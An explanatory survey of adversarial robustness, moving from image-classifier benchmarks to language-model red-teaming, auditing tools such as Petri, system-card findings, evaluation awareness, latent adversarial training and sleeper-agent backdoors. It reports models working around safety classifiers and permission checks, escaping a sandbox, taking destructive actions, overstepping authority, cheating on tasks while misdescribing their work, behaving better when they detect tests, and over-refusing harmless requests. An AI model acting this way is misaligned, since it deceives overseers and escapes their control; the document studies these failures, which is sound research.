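MeanSparse is an addition to a trained network that removes small variations in the neurons' outputs. On CIFAR-10 it appeared to raise the leading network's robust accuracy to 75.3%, which *VanillaBench* lists as the record. But an attack that worked around MeanSparse reduced the figure to 73.1%, lower than the same network scores without MeanSparse. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where the figure fell from 44.8% to 42.3%. RobustBench therefore ranks MeanSparse second on both lists. The two MeanSparse figures in the table come from AutoAttack alone and may also be too high.

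A much better ImageNet result is missing from the leaderboard. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a giant vision transformer on a collection of a billion web images. The model reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record. To reduce the computation, they trained mostly on 84-pixel images and used larger ones only at the end.

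Progress on ImageNet has been fast. In 2022, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported 47.6%, a month before *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* presented 38.6% as a record.

A clean accuracy of 93.7% should be judged against what an ordinary network achieves. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. Where a published accuracy was available for exactly the same design with ordinary training, the robust versions were on average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 under L2, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The true loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be larger, because about a quarter of the robust L∞ networks used extra training data, which would probably have helped the ordinary ones as well.

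### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict what more computation would achieve. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. Better synthetic images lower both E and B. The formula helped the researchers find more efficient settings. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same amount of training computation. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for the amount of data.

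The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. The study's best network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The prediction could easily be wrong, because it extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude and assumes today's training methods and network designs. It mainly suggests that scale alone is an impractical way to reach 90%.

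The predicted ceiling is close to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for people. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and on average they labelled about 64% of them correctly. The team assumed that people would get every image right that the network got right, which favours people, and so estimated human accuracy at 90.5%, compared with the network's robust accuracy of 73.7%. They judged 727 of the missed images invalid because they no longer clearly showed what their labels said. Excluding these raises the estimate for people to 96.5% and the network's accuracy to 79.5%. The gap is still large, and invalid images explain only about a quarter of the network's failures.

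Bartoldson and colleagues found in preliminary tests that attacks during training may also produce such images. The network then learns to keep labeling an image as a horse even when it no longer looks like one.

### Protection against other changes

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 values by 0.03 each. A common L1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change twelve values from 0 to 1. The L∞ attack never produces such a change, so the network never trains on one. *Adversarial Frontiers* points out that public benchmarks don't cover changes to a few pixels, and that a network may be much weaker against them than against changes spread over the whole image.

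Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, for example, seemed to resist large L2 changes as well as the L∞ changes it had trained on. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked it with other methods and found it highly vulnerable to L2 changes. Against attacks that limited the number of altered pixels, it was less robust than an undefended network. Its accuracy also dropped sharply when L∞ changes slightly exceeded the training limit of 0.3.

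Large ImageNet networks do better, but their robustness varies with the type of attack. The giant transformer in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* keeps 70.4% accuracy under L2 attacks but only 46.7% under L1. The network's design also affects robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first layer of a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares, with a few convolutional layers. This improved robustness to L∞ changes, and improved it even more against L1 and L2 attacks, which the network had not trained on.

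Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. An adversarially trained network learns to ignore fine detail, which noise affects, and to rely more on broad areas of the picture, which fog changes.

Making a network robust does not necessarily make it classify images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for instance with one labeling a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with them 49% to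 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

The first figure is weak evidence against the four networks. Exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whichever label a person chooses, so the average for the four has to be 50%. The result shows only that none of them was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. A fairer test involved 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. So robust networks share some of people's judgement, but a good deal less than people share with one another.

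### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Under some conditions, training on adversarial examples improves accuracy on clean images. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) did this with AdvProp, introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output using the mean and variance of the current batch. Xie and colleagues argued that clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so one shared set of values suits neither. AdvProp trains on both kinds of image but keeps separate normalisation values for each. After training, it uses only the values for clean images.

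AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier, by 0.7 points. It also raised accuracy by 7.0 points on a set of unusually difficult photographs and improved results on corrupted images. AdvProp uses adversarial images as extra training data and, unlike Mądry and colleagues' method, does not aim to make the network withstand attacks.

Adversarial training with a very small budget can have a similar effect without separate normalisation. *RobustART* (2021) reports that a budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual ImageNet budget, raised the clean accuracy of transformers and of MLP-Mixers, a related design, but lowered that of convolutional networks.

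The linear example suggests why a small budget does less harm. With ε = 0.01 instead of 0.1, an attacker can reduce the weak features only from 0.05 to 0.04, so they still point to the right class. Dropping them would lower the worst-case score from 2.78 to 1.98, so training would keep them. This explains why accuracy did not fall, but not why it rose, or why convolutional networks lost accuracy at the same budget.

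## How are counterexamples found and used in language models?

A language model writes text in response to text, so a counterexample is a prompt or conversation that leads it to do something its developers have ruled out, such as helping to build a weapon, insulting the user or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Developers test and train language models on these inputs much as they do with image classifiers. But they can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel value, and they can't tell whether a page-long answer is wrong by checking it against a stored label.

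### Changing text without changing its meaning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and computes everything else from those numbers. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a small step along it usually gives an embedding that belongs to no token. An attacker who needs a real prompt must choose whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings for a prompt.

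Searches such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) use the gradient to shortlist substitutions, then run the model to see which ones work. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that an early defence called R2D2 used such a search, which took 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes through the model to make one example.

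The size of an edit is also a poor guide to whether it preserves the meaning. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", while a complete rewrite may preserve the meaning. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, point out that people who want to spread harmful posts have a reason to preserve the meaning, since a threat that readers no longer recognize as one is useless to them. This incentive doesn't apply to a testing program, so somebody must check its edits.

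Chai and colleagues sort attacks by whether they change characters, words or whole sentences. In work they review, look-alike and invisible characters cut one hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Text rewritten by a language model fooled another hate-speech detector 90.7% of the time, but a misinformation detector only 15.7% of the time. A defence against one of these types of attack can fail against the others, just as training an image classifier against L∞ changes can leave it vulnerable to L1 changes.

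### Asking the same thing in other words

The unchanged-answer rule also applies to text, so a model should treat two prompts with the same meaning alike. Xhonneux and colleagues came across violations while chatting with models trained to resist attacks. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when they began the request with "Could you please". It also refused some harmful requests phrased as commands but complied when they were phrased differently. Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased that way.

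Chai and colleagues use rewording as a defence. A language model writes several versions of a post, a detector scores each one, and the program averages the scores. If the original post gets a harmfulness score of 0.2 and four rewordings get 0.8 each, the average is 0.68, and the program flags the post. They prove that the chance of a correct answer has a lower bound, which rises with the number of versions. They assume that the rewordings keep the meaning and that the detector usually classifies such posts correctly. Averaging offers little protection against an idea that the detector misjudges in any wording.

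### One model writes questions for another

Rewording requires an existing prompt, but Perez, Huang and colleagues generated the prompts too in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to write opening questions for a chatbot that also ran on Gopher. A smaller version of Gopher, which they had trained on labelled conversations, classified each reply as offensive or not.

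The researchers first prompted Gopher only for a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million, and the judge marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, giving 18,444 failures. To get more, the researchers added some of Gopher's questions to the prompt as examples, picking each with probability proportional to e^(10r), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. This method is similar to fuzzing from a list of seed inputs, except that a language model produces the mutations.

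They also trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot replied offensively. The chatbot's failure rate rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", often asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With a stronger penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, the question writer produced questions that were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human attackers.

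About 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the model's first batch of half a million, so the model was better at finding inoffensive questions that drew offensive replies from the chatbot. With other prompts and judges, the method also uncovered leaked training text and real phone numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own.

All of these counts depend on the judge, and Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier can raise false alarms and miss whole kinds of failure. The writer, the chatbot and the judge also came from one family of models, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

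### Auditing agents

An offensive sentence is a simple failure to define. Newer models also use software tools and carry out long tasks, and a tester may want to know whether a model would hide a mistake or exceed its authority. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that stages such situations:

1. A researcher describes a situation in plain language, which Petri calls a seed instruction.
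2. An auditor, itself a language model, plans the test and writes the target's instructions. It then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the target calls.
3. The auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different turn.
4. A judge, another language model, scores the transcript for deception, flattery, cooperation with misuse and other traits.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

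The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, the target model worked inside a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. This suggests they were responding to a familiar story pattern rather than to actual harm.

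The researchers also removed one element of the scenario at a time. When they removed the instruction to act independently, GPT-5's score for reporting fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05. This kind of test is perhaps the closest equivalent in auditing to a small perturbation, because the two conversations differ in only one element.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios. For each model, two auditors ran every scenario, and three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored each of the 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for acting without being asked and then misdescribing what it had done. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios invite the behaviour.

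Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer controls it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* is a collaboration with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

### What audits found in 2026

Developers publish a system card, a report on testing, with each major model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 rates the model's behaviour as roughly level with that of Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and analysis of its internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while taking them. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results so far on the company's automated behavioural audit.

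Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Opus 5 but less than in Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and more often accepted claims of authority that it couldn't verify. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have completed a task. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, in tests without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to coding and computer-using agents less often than any other model compared.

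Some of the more telling failures were found outside the audit. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in them the model was working on the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox.

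If an audit's scenarios were no more likely than ordinary use to trigger a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the failure would have less than a 4% chance of appearing in 362 conversations. Auditors can improve those odds only by guessing which situations trigger the failure.

### Who checks the judge?

Using judges from three developers reduces the risk of bias towards one company's models. A more direct check is to tell the judge which model wrote a transcript and see whether the score changes. *Section 4b*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that in such a test the bias was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while an older model, Haiku 4.5, showed measurable favouritism. According to the companion summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic also ran the audit with each of the two newer models as investigator and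 judge, and the trends agreed.

These checks test for favouritism but don't measure accuracy. Two judges that miss the same subtle lie will agree, as two classifiers do when they share an error. Judges can also be too harsh on the model being tested. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) read through attacks that an automatic grader had marked as successful and estimated that, in some cases, most of them had failed.

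People find adversarial text hard to judge too. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had two people label each test passage in an experiment on descriptions of injury. The two labelers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Searching for text that a classifier misclassifies tends to turn up cases where the right answer is unclear.

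### When the model can tell that it is a test

A language model can detect signs that a conversation is staged and respond differently, whereas an image classifier gives the same image the same label in a laboratory and on a road. If the language model behaves better during tests, an audit will underestimate how often it fails in use.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways to make its tests harder to recognize. Researchers rewrote the scenarios to add detail and make temptations less obvious, and another model checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back implausible ones. The rewriting reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 21.7%, the checker by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These figures count only cases in which the target said it was being tested.

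In the more realistic tests, several models took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they failed to detect the cue meant to provoke those actions, which now came later and among mundane material. A lower score can therefore mean that the test has become less effective at provoking the behaviour. In Petri's third version, Anthropic added an option to run the target model with a deployed product's real instructions and surrounding software.

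A model can recognise a test without saying so. For recent models, an investigator at Anthropic uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity. A judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold on this score in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card reports these percentages without estimating how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Readers would need that estimate to correct the audit's scores.

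A small outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a tempting shortcut, then added one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%, respectively. The experiment took only a couple of days and used an unusually blunt hint, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

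The same experimenter nearly dismissed some of the grader's findings as errors because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions sounded honest. But the code contained different numbers from those the model had described. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark that had exploitable flaws, so its low cheating rates on tests that looked like traps don't show that it had stopped cheating in general.

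### Training against human attackers

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know whether training on counterexamples could make a serious failure extremely rare. They chose injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model continued a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced or worsened an injury. A counterexample was an injury that the classifier let through.

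They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, about 10% of them with injuries. Then came three rounds of attack:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but got a low injury score. This gave 1,492 training passages.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. After labelling, they had another 12,514.
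- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements that lowered the score. This gave 4,904 more.

Ziegler and colleagues call this adversarial training, but it is closer to repeated batch retraining, because each new classifier learned from a stored collection. They removed one ordinary passage for every adversarial one they added, so a larger training set can't explain the results. But injuries were far more common in the passages from the two human rounds (46% and 62%) than in the ordinary ones, which may itself have helped.

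Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the original one. Each success took 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool, and 44 minutes instead of 20 without it. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so retraining had apparently left old weaknesses in place without creating many new ones. In the road-scene experiment, by contrast, later rounds made some earlier failures worse.

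On ordinary stories, training on attacks made no measurable difference. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The researchers estimate that about 3 in 100,000 sentences that passed the original filter contained an injury, compared with about 2 in 100,000 for the final filter. With so few failures, the two rates could easily be equal. Most of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The final classifier blocked anything with an injury score above 0.18%, including about a quarter of harmless passages. Because the story generator could try again after a block, readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

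The remaining failures were milder on average, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of only ten passages per classifier. The worst of the ten against the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final one only implied that somebody's father had died. When members of the team attacked the final classifier, they found more direct injuries than the contractors had, partly because they used different strategies. Doubling the contractors' time is a real gain, but it only measures how well the classifier resists those contractors.

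### Perturbing numbers instead of words

Human attackers are too slow to supply fresh examples at every training step, and searches over tokens are expensive. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore let the attack move the embeddings freely within a budget, including to points that correspond to no text:

1. Take a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer.
2. Keep the weights fixed, and change the request's embeddings in ten small steps to make the harmful answer more probable. Each token's change must stay within a fixed L2 distance.
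3. Update the weights to make the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The loss has a term for each aim:

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

This is the attack-then-update scheme used for images, except that the attack targets one particular bad output. It needs ten forward and ten backward passes per example, about 1/128 as many as R2D2 needs. A second version, CAPO, drops the last term and instead penalises drifting too far from the original model. Its whole training run took about 1/299 as many passes as R2D2's.

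Protection against these artificial changes carried over to real text. PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request for another, succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against the same type of model trained with the new method. The same fine-tuning without the attacks did not make models more robust. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 harmful requests. Even if the requests were a random sample, no failures in 40 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

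Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under token attacks. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models, so the correlation is weak evidence that developers can rely on embedding attacks, which take less compute, for testing.

Needless refusals are the language-model counterpart of lost clean accuracy, and ordinary benchmarks can miss them. Many multiple-choice tests leave out the formatting that marks text as a user's message, so a model can score well on them and still refuse most requests in a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave the models 40 harmless commands in chat format, R2D2 refused far more of them than the models trained with the new methods did.

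Sheshadri and colleagues moved the attack deeper into the model. In latent adversarial training, the attack perturbs the activity of hidden layers, where a change may act on something closer to an idea than to a word. They attacked four layers at once, combined this with embedding attacks, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded against Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal perturbations |
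|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in style, compared with 100% before. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The older Llama-2 model answered 96.2% of harmless requests, down from 97.6%, compared with 93.8% with R2D2, which needed over 700 times as many passes. But the comparison in the table doesn't separate the effect of the hidden-layer attack from that of the embedding attack. The researchers also still got harmful answers out of the Llama-3 model by hand.

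Training may also suppress a capability without removing it. In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to lose knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking. Repeatedly retraining the models on two of the forbidden texts recovered, on average, 74.7% of the lost test performance. When the original training included latent adversarial training, the same retraining still recovered 59.9%.

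Later work mostly refines these methods. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some real token attacks to the embedding attacks with a similar running time. It also cites a result that training on short adversarial endings protects against much longer ones; the length protected against grows roughly as the square of the length used in training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why embedding attacks protect against changes to the text, using a linear model much simpler than a working chatbot. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) shows that the amount of computation required is still a main concern.

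Anthropic has also had Claude devise the training fixes. Claude found methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour without making the trained models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during development, on Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks are stronger than retesting a fix on the failures that prompted it, but a model that behaves better only when it recognises a test could also do well on them.

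### Behaviour hidden behind a trigger

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues tested what happens when attackers can't find the input that sets off a model's bad behaviour. They trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. In one design, described by Sheshadri and colleagues, the trigger was any sign that the year was 2024. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the bad behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training on prompts that brought it out without the trigger.

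The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts that the attackers had found, but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely. This is an easy way for training to lower the loss. If a model misbehaves on the trigger and on some prompts that resemble it, and the training data contains only the similar prompts, learning to tell them apart from the trigger removes every failure that the developers can see.

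Latent adversarial training may get round this, because the attack can push the model's internal activity towards the bad behaviour even when the trigger is unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on five models in which other researchers had planted keyword triggers. They scored the models' answers to prompts containing the trigger, with higher scores for safer answers. In one model, ordinary preference training raised the score from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7. Latent attacks also helped in the other four models, though the gain over preference training alone was smaller in three of them, at 4 to 7 points.

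They call the method a solution to the sleeper-agent problem, which goes beyond their evidence. They didn't test Hubinger and colleagues' models, their own models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they knew roughly what sort of harm to look for. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular behaviour wouldn't know what to target with the attack.

In all these experiments, somebody planted the behaviour, so the results may not apply to faults that arise by accident. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models directly to behave in sharply different ways with and without the trigger. An accidental fault may show up in many situations, which would make it easier to find and train away. Success at removing planted keywords may also be unrepresentative, since an accidental fault may have no single trigger.

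Fable 5.2's shortcut-taking weakens the first half of this objection. No one has reported planting this behaviour, yet it fell from 34% to 7% when a single line announced a test. The difference between its behaviour with and without that line is far less sharp than in a sleeper agent, and one quick experiment can't show how the difference arose. But if ordinary training can make a model behave better when there are signs of a test, training it on more failures found in recognisable tests could strengthen that tendency.
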